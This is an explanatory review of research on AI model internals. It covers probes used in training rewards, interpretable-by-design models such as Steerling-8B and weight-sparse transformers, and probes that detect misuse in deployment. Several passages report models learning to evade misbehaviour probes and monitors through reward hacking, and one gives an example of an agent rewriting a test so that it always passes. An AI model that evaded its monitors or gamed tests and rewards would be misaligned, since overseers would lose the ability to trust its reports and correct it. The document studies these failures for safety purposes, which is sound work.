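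Leaving the probe out of training, as Mowshowitz's rule requires, would not have kept it working, because ordinary training on the output broke it too. The rule may still be wise, but a developer who follows it has to retest old probes before trusting them.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) found something similar in a model with a billion weights. They used a probe to choose which of the model's own answers the model should learn to prefer, so no gradient passed through the probe. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and other probes not used in the fine-tuning still detected toxicity with an AUC of 0.938. Choosing the answers with an ordinary text classifier instead reduced toxic replies to 11% but damaged the held-out probes more, leaving them with an AUC of 0.866.

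Wehner and Fritz also put a probe in the loss while fine-tuning the model on toxic comments. This had little effect, with 35% of replies toxic compared with 38% without the probe. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, with an AUC of 0.942 to 0.958 instead of 0.974, and newly trained probes recovered most of the lost accuracy. The pattern agrees with the derivation, but they ran each version once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the gap between 14% and 11% is three replies.

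The worst results come from tasks that leave a model no honest way to succeed. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes an experiment in which Gupta and Jenner directly rewarded a model for harmful answers that a probe failed to flag, and the model learned to produce them. To test whether the text alone explained this, they ran identical answers through the original and trained models. About 30% of the effect remained, which must have come from changes in the activations, even though no gradient had passed through the probe. Probes that score one token at a time were vulnerable, while attention probes and probes that use the highest score in an answer kept working.

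These studies suggest that using a probe in the reward is reasonably safe when an honest solution is easy to find and gets nearly as much reward as a hack. Goodfire's hallucination experiment fit these conditions because admitting uncertainty is easy. The long, difficult tasks on which developers train their best agents may fit them much less well.

### When honesty earns more

A small invented example shows how the penalties interact. A model can solve a task honestly, hack it in the obvious way, or use a hack that the detector mostly misses. Each option has a task reward, a detector score, and a KL cost for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Training favours whichever option has the highest

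total = task reward − λ × detector score − β × KL cost

| Option | Task reward | Detector score | KL cost | Total with λ = 0.5, β = 0 | Total with λ = 0.5, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Plain hack | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Undetected hack | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Without any penalty, both hacks score 1.0 and honesty scores 0.8. The detector alone removes the plain hack, but the undetected hack still scores highest, which is the outcome Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky warn about. With the KL penalty added, honesty scores highest.

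A heavier detector penalty would also work here, but only if λ were above 2, four times its present value. Even then, the undetected hack would have to score at least a little higher on the detector than honest work. If it scored 0.05, it would beat the honest solution at every value of λ, and raising λ would widen the gap. Some of the models in the coding experiment ended up with lower detector scores than honest ones. The KL penalty does not have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on the detector. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the hack that scores 0.05 earns 0.675, which is still less than the honest solution earns.

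The KL penalty helps only when honesty is closer than hacking to what the model already does. The table is based on the assumption that honest work requires no change in the model's behaviour, but training is meant to teach the model something. If learning the honest solution led to a KL divergence of 2, its total would be 0.55, lower than the undetected hack's 0.60. Honesty is plausibly the closer option for short Python functions that the model can nearly write anyway, but this is less plausible for a long run meant to teach abilities the model lacks.

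*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the break-in at Hugging Face. It considers an agent that is rewarded for completing its mission and penalised when an imperfect monitor detects it breaking a safety rule. Whenever breaking the rule yields a higher average reward after penalties, training favours a model that treats the rule as an obstacle to get around rather than as evidence of what people want. More training can then make the model less safe by making it better at evading the monitor.

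Baum does not think better monitors solve this, because they lead to a "cat-and-mouse game" in which even one loss may be unacceptable. Baum argues that separate training in good behaviour doesn't solve it either, if a model can distinguish that training from training on tasks and learns to follow the rules only in the former. These arguments about incentives don't establish how often real training produces misbehaviour that the detector misses. In the coding experiment, strong enough penalties did prevent it. But Baum is right that a developer needs some evidence that training has favoured honesty, beyond the fact that the detector flags nothing.

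### Keeping a check out of training

The usual answer is a held-out check, a measurement that developers never use in training and keep for testing the finished model. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* credits Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with the best statement of this rule. In his version, developers may train on some measures of good behaviour, but they must keep others for checking the result and must not train on those or anything remotely similar.

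This is more permissive than Mowshowitz's rule, since it allows some training on internals, but it is harder to apply because someone has to decide what counts as similar. Training that puts pressure on one of two detectors might make both fail, or the two might have had the same blind spots from the beginning. The review advises caution until more is known about how strongly different monitors are related, which its authors' research group, Aether, is studying.

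In the coding experiment, the general deception probes failed whether they dated from before or after the reinforcement learning. A developer who had saved several of them would have seen several reassuring results, all wrong for the same reason.

The fresh probe worked, but building it required examples from the trained model that the researchers already knew were hardcoded. Retraining a probe after the fact therefore works best for faults that people could have found without one, such as hardcoding in short programs, where anyone can inspect the code. Nobody can label examples of a hidden aim, so an auditor looking for one would have only the general probes.

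#### Nanda's case for research

Neel Nanda defended research on training with internals in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that some goals are easier to specify using a model's internals, such as getting it to do the right thing for the right reason and not only because it is being watched. He also thinks critics hold internals to an unfairly high standard. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and developers accept training on outputs even though it can make their tests of outputs less reliable. Nanda sees no reason in principle why internals should be different, and thinks only experiments can settle the question.

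One commenter replied that the order matters. If training on behaviour makes behavioural tests unreliable, people can still check the model's written reasoning, and if that fails, its activations. Once training has made the activations unreliable too, they have nothing left to check. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many techniques. If linear probes fail, nonlinear probes or activation oracles may still work, and a probe for one concept may keep working when a probe for another fails.

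Nanda was unsure whether interpretability is good enough to be worth saving as a test. He wrote, "We don't have lie detectors that I trust", and considered the readings in Anthropic's model reports experimental. This weakens the objection somewhat, because losing a poor instrument matters less. But the instruments have since improved and written reasoning has become less informative, so developers have more to lose now than when he wrote this.

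Nanda is most worried about methods that retrain the probe every hundred steps or so. A model can escape a fixed probe with a small change, and a new probe will then probably work. If developers keep replacing the probe during training, he expects them to end up with a model that no probe can read. Another commenter objected that a model that has escaped several linear probes in a simple way will probably keep doing so, with no need for a more complicated method. In the coding experiment, periodic retraining made little difference to how often models ended up honest. That result doesn't settle Nanda's concern, which is whether the finished model can still be probed.

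Nanda also argued that the research carried little immediate risk, because fitting such methods into leading companies' training systems would be a "massive pain". Some commenters disagreed, and one estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take at most a few days and very little computation.

Nanda granted that putting a fixed probe in the reward would be only "fairly annoying". The company would have to run the probe while the model writes, or process the text a second time, and engineers resist adding complexity to large runs because they are expensive. But he also noted that reward models, which companies have used in the past, are basically probes already, since they can score an answer from their own last layer. This suggests that it can be done, and the commenters seem closer to the truth about a fixed probe. The methods that worry people most, which send gradients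 through a probe or keep retraining it, do require difficult changes.

This dispute affects how cautious researchers should be about publishing. If the methods are cheap, a company might adopt one that appears to stop reward hacking before anyone has a held-out check to confirm that it does. One critic expected this to happen because companies tend to assume that a technique is harmless until somebody proves otherwise. Nanda replied that proving harm would be easy, and that he would probably assign the work to a junior researcher. He added that someone would have to show both that the tool had been useful and that it had broken.

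#### Separate tools for training and testing

Goodfire proposes dividing the tools by how much compute they need. Tools used during training run constantly, so they have to be light on compute, as sparse autoencoders and similar methods are. A developer tests a finished model only once before release and can use slow, thorough methods, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model for a long time.

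This division is practical, but the tools may be less independent than they look. Goodfire acknowledges that the diversity of interpretability tools is limited if they all rely on some shared principle, such as superposition. A model that moved a concept out of reach of one tool might also move it out of reach of the others. Goodfire puts more hope in activation oracles and other flexible tools because they assume less about how a model stores information. It calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before being used on a leading model.

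A developer could test such a split by planting a known fault in several models, penalising it with the tools used in training, and then measuring how often the held-back tools still find it in the models that kept it. If they found it as often as before the training, the split would have worked for that fault. The coding experiment shows why the developer should also include models trained without any penalty. Otherwise, the developer could blame the penalty for damage done by ordinary training.

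#### Byrnes's conditional defence

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, accepts the objection for language models but still sees promise in the general idea. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he calls the straightforward version "almost definitely a very bad idea" unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect any troubling thought. But he thinks evolution produced another version. People feel distress when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside the brain's own learned model of the world, much as a probe reads activations.

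Byrnes argues that this doesn't ruin people's beliefs because the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways. Beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong, and desires change in response to reward. A painful belief can make someone want to help, but the pain does not directly change the belief. But in a language model, the same weights hold whatever beliefs and desires the model has, and every update can change both.

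The protection is incomplete even in people. Someone distressed by news of a famine can relieve the distress by sending money or by no longer reading the news. Byrnes grants that human compassion is less dependable in practice than in theory, and in February 2026 he added a correction that concedes much of the argument about selection. If a system happens to deceive people without setting off the alarm, the reward will make it do so more often. A plan that only partly evades the alarm may also earn a partial reward, and training can then improve it step by step. The separation only ensures that the reward does not directly create such plans.

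To apply this to a language model, developers would have to send the reward only to weights that hold desires. A commenter on the essay suggested using gradient routing to do this, but cautioned that such weights may not exist and that it is unclear how to create them without making a model less capable than its competitors.

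## Models built to be interpretable from the start

Developers can assign roles to some parts of a model before training begins, instead of searching the trained network for weights that play a particular role. Guide Labs, a start-up, adds a layer of labelled concepts just before a model's output. Researchers at OpenAI hold most of a model's weights at zero, which leaves fewer connections to follow.

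Guide Labs has a commercial interest in its results. The company raised $9 million in 2024 and plans to sell access to a larger model, according to PoweredbyAI's *Guide Labs debuts a new kind of interpretable LLM*. In June 2026, it launched Clarity, a product that runs on its current model, Steerling-8B.

### How concepts enter the model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. To label the training text, the team first had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, ranging from topics such as Mediterranean cuisine to qualities such as sarcasm. A smaller model then labelled the whole corpus, about 11 billion passages. When people saw only the words most typical of a concept, they rated those words a recognisable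 concept in 55% of responses and noise in 17%.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion model. It learns by filling in tokens that the training program has hidden behind a mask, and it writes in blocks of 64 tokens. In an ordinary transformer, the activation h from the last layer goes straight to the output step, which gives every possible token a score. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = known + discovered + remainder

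The known part is a sum of directions, one for each labelled concept, multiplied by strengths between 0 and 1. The discovered part has the same form but covers 101,196 concepts that have no labels and that the model develops during training. The remainder is whatever these two parts leave out. Because the output step is linear, the score of any token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = known · w(y) + discovered · w(y) + remainder · w(y)

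Here w(y) is the list of output weights for that token. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts per token, few enough for a person to read.

Training adds three losses to the usual prediction loss. The concept loss penalises concept strengths that don't match the labels. The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to capture what the labels leave out, and the independence loss penalises discovered concepts that duplicate the known ones.

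The labels apply to whole passages, so the program combines a concept's strengths kₜ at the hidden tokens into one probability:

p = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

If a concept's strengths at three tokens are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.71. A high strength at a single token is enough to satisfy the label.

### Tracing an answer

To trace an answer to concepts, the software ranks them by how much they added to the scores of the tokens the model chose.

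To trace an answer to the prompt, the software gradually changes each word's vector from the mask's vector to the word's own and adds up the effect on the answer's score. Steerling-8B learned in training that a mask means missing information. Most ordinary language models have no such signal, so blanking out a word gives them a kind of input they never saw in training, and the change in their output may be a poor measure of the word's influence.

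The link to training data is weaker. The software converts the answer into a vector and retrieves the most similar passages from the corpus. Madsen and colleagues call this similarity rather than influence, since removing a retrieved passage from the training data might change nothing. The company's chief executive, Adebayo (2024), writes in the essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (updated March 2026) that users can trace which training documents "drove" an output, but the paper does not support that claim.

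Adebayo also reports that suppressing the concepts responsible for harmful outputs cut the share of such outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples achieved.

### Scaling and performance

Guide Labs claims that models of this kind become easier to understand as they get larger. Madsen and colleagues trained a series of small models with and without the concept module. As compute increased, those with the module detected labelled concepts more accurately, separated known from discovered concepts better, and relied less on the remainder.

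Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) distinguishes the effects of model size from those of training data. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping them separate, while more training text brought each concept's direction closer to the meaning of its label. A formula with one term for size and another for data explained 62–94% of the variation between models, compared with 49–75% for compute alone.

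The company stresses that Steerling-8B separated known and discovered concepts better than predicted. Its independence loss was 1.55, compared with the 2.16 predicted by the formula based on compute alone. But the formula that better fits the small models predicted 0.62, so by that standard the result was much worse than expected. The loss rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning.

Madsen and colleagues also conclude that the penalty for adding the concept module does not grow with scale. They describe the evidence as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the small models with the module span a factor of about 31, and those without it a factor of about 17. Guide Labs did not test the conclusion directly by training an 8-billion-weight model without the module on the same data. The module's share of the weights shrinks from 89% in the smallest models to 4% in Steerling-8B, but only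 because the concept library stays the same size. The company hopes to expand the library to millions of concepts.

The available comparison is with other developers' models, which the paper estimates used 2 to 16 times as much compute. GSM8K, one of the seven benchmarks, consists of school math problems.

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks (%) | Average without GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
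| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B's average is about 11% below the mean for the other six models. It beats Llama 2 and DeepSeek overall only because of its GSM8K score, which a late phase of training with extra mathematics raised from 14% to 44%. After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks, which is about a quarter below the mean of five comparable models.

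Some of this gap has nothing to do with interpretability. Steerling-8B used less training compute, and late in pretraining the training program hid too many tokens. That mistake lowered the model's score on the knowledge test MMLU by about a quarter from its peak, though later training reversed the drop. The results show that a model with a concept module can be reasonably capable, but not how much the module reduces capability.

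### Faithful but arbitrary explanations

Madsen and colleagues have a more basic objection to studying ordinary models after training. Many different networks can perform equally well on the same data, and which one a developer gets depends partly on chance. Even a perfectly faithful explanation therefore describes only one of the many networks that training could have produced.

Suppose a loan-approval model takes each applicant's income x₁ and house size x₂ as inputs, and the two are always equal in the training data. One training run might produce a model that computes 2x₁, and another might produce a model that computes 2x₂. The models give the same answer for every applicant in the data, but a true explanation of the first mentions only income, while a true explanation of the second mentions only house size.

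This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about lending from the model or reuse an explanation after retraining, but it matters much less for control. If a new applicant has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the first model outputs 2 and the second outputs 6. Whoever is responsible for the second model needs to know that its output depends on houses, because that model is making the decisions, even if chance produced it.

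Guide Labs sets the list of concepts before training, so that explanations from every run use the same concepts. The weights will still differ between runs, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, and two runs could attribute the same answer to different concepts on the list.

The company has stronger evidence for its argument that many explanations are not faithful in the first place. Adebayo shows that fifteen methods for highlighting the important parts of a picture still produced plausible highlights for an image classifier whose last layer had been replaced with random numbers. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points also find different features in the same model.

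### What can get past the labelled concepts

The remainder is the most obvious way for information to bypass the labelled concepts. It is defined as h minus the other two parts, so the three always add up to h, and the output step receives exactly what it would have received without the module. If the module listed the wrong concepts, the remainder would offset the error and the model would write the same text. Randomly dropping some of the remainder during training discourages the model from relying on it, but when the model is used, no information has to pass through a labelled concept.

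Guide Labs tried removing the remainder from a model with 1.5 billion weights. Without it, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, was about 31%, compared with 36% for the version that kept it. The company decided that this loss was too large.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of each prediction in Steerling-8B before instruction tuning. This figure combines the known and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction has a human label. A small remainder can also decide the answer, as in this invented example:

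| Token | Known | Discovered | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "safe" | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| "unsafe" | 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

Concepts supply 87.5% of the score for "safe", yet without the remainder the model would prefer "unsafe".

Labelled concepts can also carry hidden information, a problem researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The concept's effect on the output would be reported correctly, but its label would mislead readers. To limit leakage, the training program often replaces the model's own concept strengths with the true labels. It phases this out during the last 150 billion tokens of training, because the model won't have true labels once it is in use. None of the paper's four measures of interpretability tests for leakage directly.

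In the LessWrong post *Steerling-8B*, a critic described the design as basically a sparse autoencoder placed before the output step. The critic called the concept loss an example of Mowshowitz's "most forbidden technique" and said it could make the model look interpretable without the concepts causing its decisions. The doubt about causes is harder to answer than the comparison, which seems only partly fair. The concept loss rewards the model for recognising what a text is about, so it creates no incentive to hide a fault, unlike a penalty for triggering a misbehaviour detector.

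Guide Labs' own steering tests add to that doubt. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts tested never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers added the concepts' directions to the model's activations. The team had to train the model specifically to respond to steering. The steered model then expressed the chosen concepts more strongly than the earlier version had when the researchers named the concept in the prompt, but it wrote worse. The combined scores for concept expression and writing quality were almost equal (1.15 and 1.16 out of 2).

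Even perfect labels would cover only the last step, because the model's 32 transformer layers run before the concept module. Madsen and colleagues write that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". Most concepts in the library describe what a text is about. If a coding agent rewrote a test so that it always passed, the list might well show software testing and Python, as it would for a genuine fix. An auditor would learn the subject of the code but not why the agent wrote it.

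### Weight-sparse transformers

Making the earlier layers readable requires a constraint on the whole network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code at OpenAI. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

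The researchers then tested 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do it with the rest of the model frozen at its average values. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

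The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the place where the quoted text should end. Deleting the few nodes in a task's circuit badly damaged the model's performance on that task, so the model was using them.

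Another circuit, which determines how many brackets should close a list, provided a better test of understanding. The researchers found that it averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. An auditor would want to use mechanisms in this way to predict failures in new situations, but for far more important behaviour.

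Explaining how a model handles brackets is much easier than explaining how it might deceive. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. In harder tasks, some nodes still mixed several concepts. The researchers have not found a way to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they acknowledge that more capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

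Later work has extended the idea to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary models. It also notes that a weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so explaining the weights separately does not yet explain the model.

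### What a developer would give up

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues consider them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They hope instead to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, find mechanisms in them, and look for the same mechanisms in more capable models.

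They also propose training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks called bridges that translate activations between the two. In an early test, changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating the change made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quotation mark ('). A sparse model that covered only a narrow subject, such as deception, would take less compute to train, and a developer could keep using the ordinary model. But the ordinary model would still not be readable throughout, and the bridge would also need checking.

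Guide Labs' design takes far less compute to run, and Adebayo told TechCrunch that there is "no reason" why such models could not match the frontier. Steerling-8B is still small. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 16 times as much compute to pretrain, at the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, and is itself well short of the frontier. A developer who adopted the full design would have to label the training corpus, pretrain from scratch and switch to a diffusion model. Without the switch to diffusion, the developer would lose the trained mask that makes tracing to the prompt reliable.

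Steerling-8B's training also stopped at supervised fine-tuning, whereas leading developers go on to use reinforcement learning. Much reward hacking arises during that stage, and it is where general deception probes stopped working in the coding experiment described earlier. Guide Labs has not shown that the model's concepts would keep their meanings through reinforcement learning.

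## Reading internals while a model is in use

Developers can read an ordinary model's internals in daily use, because the model computes activations for every request anyway and a probe attached to it can score them as they appear. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published designs for probes that detect users trying to misuse a model and are cheap and accurate enough for a commercial service. Detecting a model's own misaligned aims is harder, and developers have much less to report about it.

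### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a chemistry problem. As the model processes the request, the probe computes a score from the model's activations, and the server compares the score with a threshold the developer chose. If the score is below the threshold, the model starts to answer, and the probe can score each new token in the same way.

If the score passes the threshold, the server can run a second check that takes more compute, such as having a language model read the conversation. The server then blocks the answer, sends the conversation to a human reviewer or just logs it, depending on the result and the developer's rules. A reviewer who reads the conversation the next day can suspend the account, but the user will already have the answer.

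Engineers have to decide whether to hold up generation while a probe runs. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software that supports both options. An inline probe runs as part of generating the answer and can stop the request before the next token. An asynchronous probe reads activations from a queue, so it adds no delay but can only observe. Engineers also have to choose what the server does when an inline probe takes too long. It can let the answer continue unchecked, which keeps the service running, or stop it, which is safer but means that a fault in the probe interrupts the service for everyone.

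A probe also depends on how a particular version of a model arranges its activations. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not systematically tested whether probes stay reliable after routine updates. A monitor that reads text is easier to reuse across model versions.

### Why one check is not enough

Most conversations are harmless, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 10 conversations in a million are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. A second check examines only the flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones.

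| After | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| The second check | About 8 | About 10 | 45% |

A developer who blocked everything the probe flagged would refuse about 110 harmless conversations for every harmful one. After the second check, the ratio is close to one to one, and a person could read all 18 conversations in an afternoon. Because the second check runs on only about a thousandth of the traffic, it would double the total cost even if it cost a thousand times as much per conversation as the probe.

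However, the two checks together miss two harmful conversations instead of one. The example also assumes that the second check corrects most of the probe's mistakes. If both checks confuse the same chemistry homework with weapons research, far more than 1% of the false alarms will remain.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5, meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe that reads every layer of the model at once, because probes that read fewer layers performed worse. For an open model with 27 billion weights, the paper estimates that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times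 as many.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it. Suppose two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token t a different weight in the loss:

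weightₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ / τ)

Here zₜ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd token does not raise an alarm. τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can score the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless without penalty. A high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, so training pushes it down.

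When the model is in use, a running average replaces the 16-token window:

mₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁

The server stores only one number for this average, however long the answer is. Older tokens gradually drop out of it, so a long harmless opening cannot hide a harmful passage near the end. This should work for long conversations, but the probe's published accuracy tests cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens.

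In those tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. At that threshold, about 1.4% of recorded attacks got a harmful answer past the probe. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 did only slightly better. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often, which is one reason not to rely on it alone.

In the full system, exchanges that pass the probe's threshold go to a Haiku classifier that reads the text. The two scores are then combined:

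final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7, so with a final threshold of zero the exchange continues. Combining them works well because they make fairly different mistakes. Their scores were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers.

Anthropic tested the system on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, recording what it would have done. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. That is about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals per million exchanges. If only 10 of those million were harmful, at least 490 of the refusals would be mistakes. These mistakes would be a small inconvenience for users as a group, but a refusal alone would be poor evidence that a particular user had asked for something harmful.

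The system uses 3.5% as much compute as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers. Anthropic had earlier reported that its classifiers added 23% to the cost of running a model. If that figure applies to the same generation, the new system adds less than 1%. An intermediate version with two text classifiers refused slightly less traffic (0.036%) but needed about eight times as much compute, so the probe mainly helped by reducing compute.

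Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the system over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. None found a method that produced detailed answers to all eight target questions. At the previous generation's rate per attempt, they would have found three or four serious weaknesses. The new system is probably stronger, but a difference this small could be partly luck.

### Google DeepMind's probes and very long inputs

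In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which look much like requests from people defending their own systems. The probes read one layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash and score only the user's input, which can be up to about a million tokens long. Attention probes that worked on short prompts failed badly on long ones.

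The reason is that an attention probe divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens. Suppose one revealing token has a relevance score of 10 and every other token has a score of 0. Its share of the weight in a prompt of n tokens is

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

That is 96% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 2.4% for one of 900,000. Each harmless token has little effect on the score, but there are so many that together they determine it.

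Kramár and colleagues therefore compute the weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and use the highest result. A longer prompt no longer dilutes the signal, but it does give the probe more chances to raise a false alarm.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
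| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe with windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The weighted error includes several other tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The probe with windows did almost as well without any long prompts in its training data.

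It did worse on other tests, missing 26% of harmful conversations spread over several turns and 42% of prompts from automated adversarial testing, and flagging 6.7% of short, harmless questions about cybersecurity. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

Their system uses two thresholds on the probe's score to decide which prompts get a second check. It passes prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to a language model. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. Running the probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model. In Anthropic's design, the classifier's score can override a strong alarm from the probe. Here a high enough probe score is final, so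 the upper threshold has to produce very few false alarms when attacks are rare.

Google has since put probes informed by this work into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

### Agents that work for hours

Agents are also difficult to monitor because harmful and harmless steps can alternate within a long session. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe is a small recurrent network that updates a memory of 128 numbers at every token, so each score can reflect earlier messages. The researchers labelled each request, action or explanation separately, so the probe learned to raise an alarm at a harmful request and drop it when the model refuses.

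With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test sessions, while Kimi K3 caught 72.7% by reading the text. With a stricter limit of 1%, the figures fell to 65.0% and 27.7%. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on over a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each passage.

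The probe, at its looser setting, flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions with real users. Three language models that read the whole sessions flagged between 0% and 0.09%. At 0.56%, a million harmless sessions would produce 5,600 false alarms, so a second check is still necessary.

Timing also matters, because agents can delete files or attack a server. In 66% of 2,828 harmful test sessions, the first alarm came before or during the first harmful passage. It came later in 28% and never in 6%. When the alarm came later, stopping the agent at that point could have been too late to prevent some of the harm.

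Running the probe also takes up more of a server's capacity than its arithmetic alone would require. With 64 users on a server with four GPUs, a probe that shared a GPU with the model reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth GPU shrank the reduction in output to 0.6%, but output per GPU was then about a fifth lower than without the probe. A developer might recover much of that lost output per GPU if one GPU could run the probes for several copies of the model.

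Developers can check for misuse with little extra compute and without reading activations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude rate the safety of each conversation just after it answers. The server has already processed the conversation, so the rating adds only a short instruction and a few more tokens. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June, these ratings have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. They come too late to stop the answer they assess, but they weaken the argument that developers need probes because every alternative takes too much compute.

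### Changing activations instead of blocking

Once a probe raises an alarm, the server can change the model's activations and let it continue. Ordinary steering shifts every activation along a direction v, whether or not it needs correcting. Activation capping intervenes only when an activation leaves its usual range. If v has length 1 and the lower limit is L, the rule is

h → h + max(0, L − h · v) v

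With a limit of 2, an activation that measures 0.5 along v rises to 2, and one that already measures 3 stays the same.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the MATS research programme, tested capping on open models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They recorded activations for 275 characters and found a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its usual character as a helpful assistant. Emotional conversations and discussions of AI consciousness tended to push the models away from that character, and models that had moved further gave more harmful answers. Capping cut the success rate of jailbreaks that rely on a change of character by about 60%, without lowering scores on four benchmarks for following instructions, knowledge, mathematics and emotional understanding.

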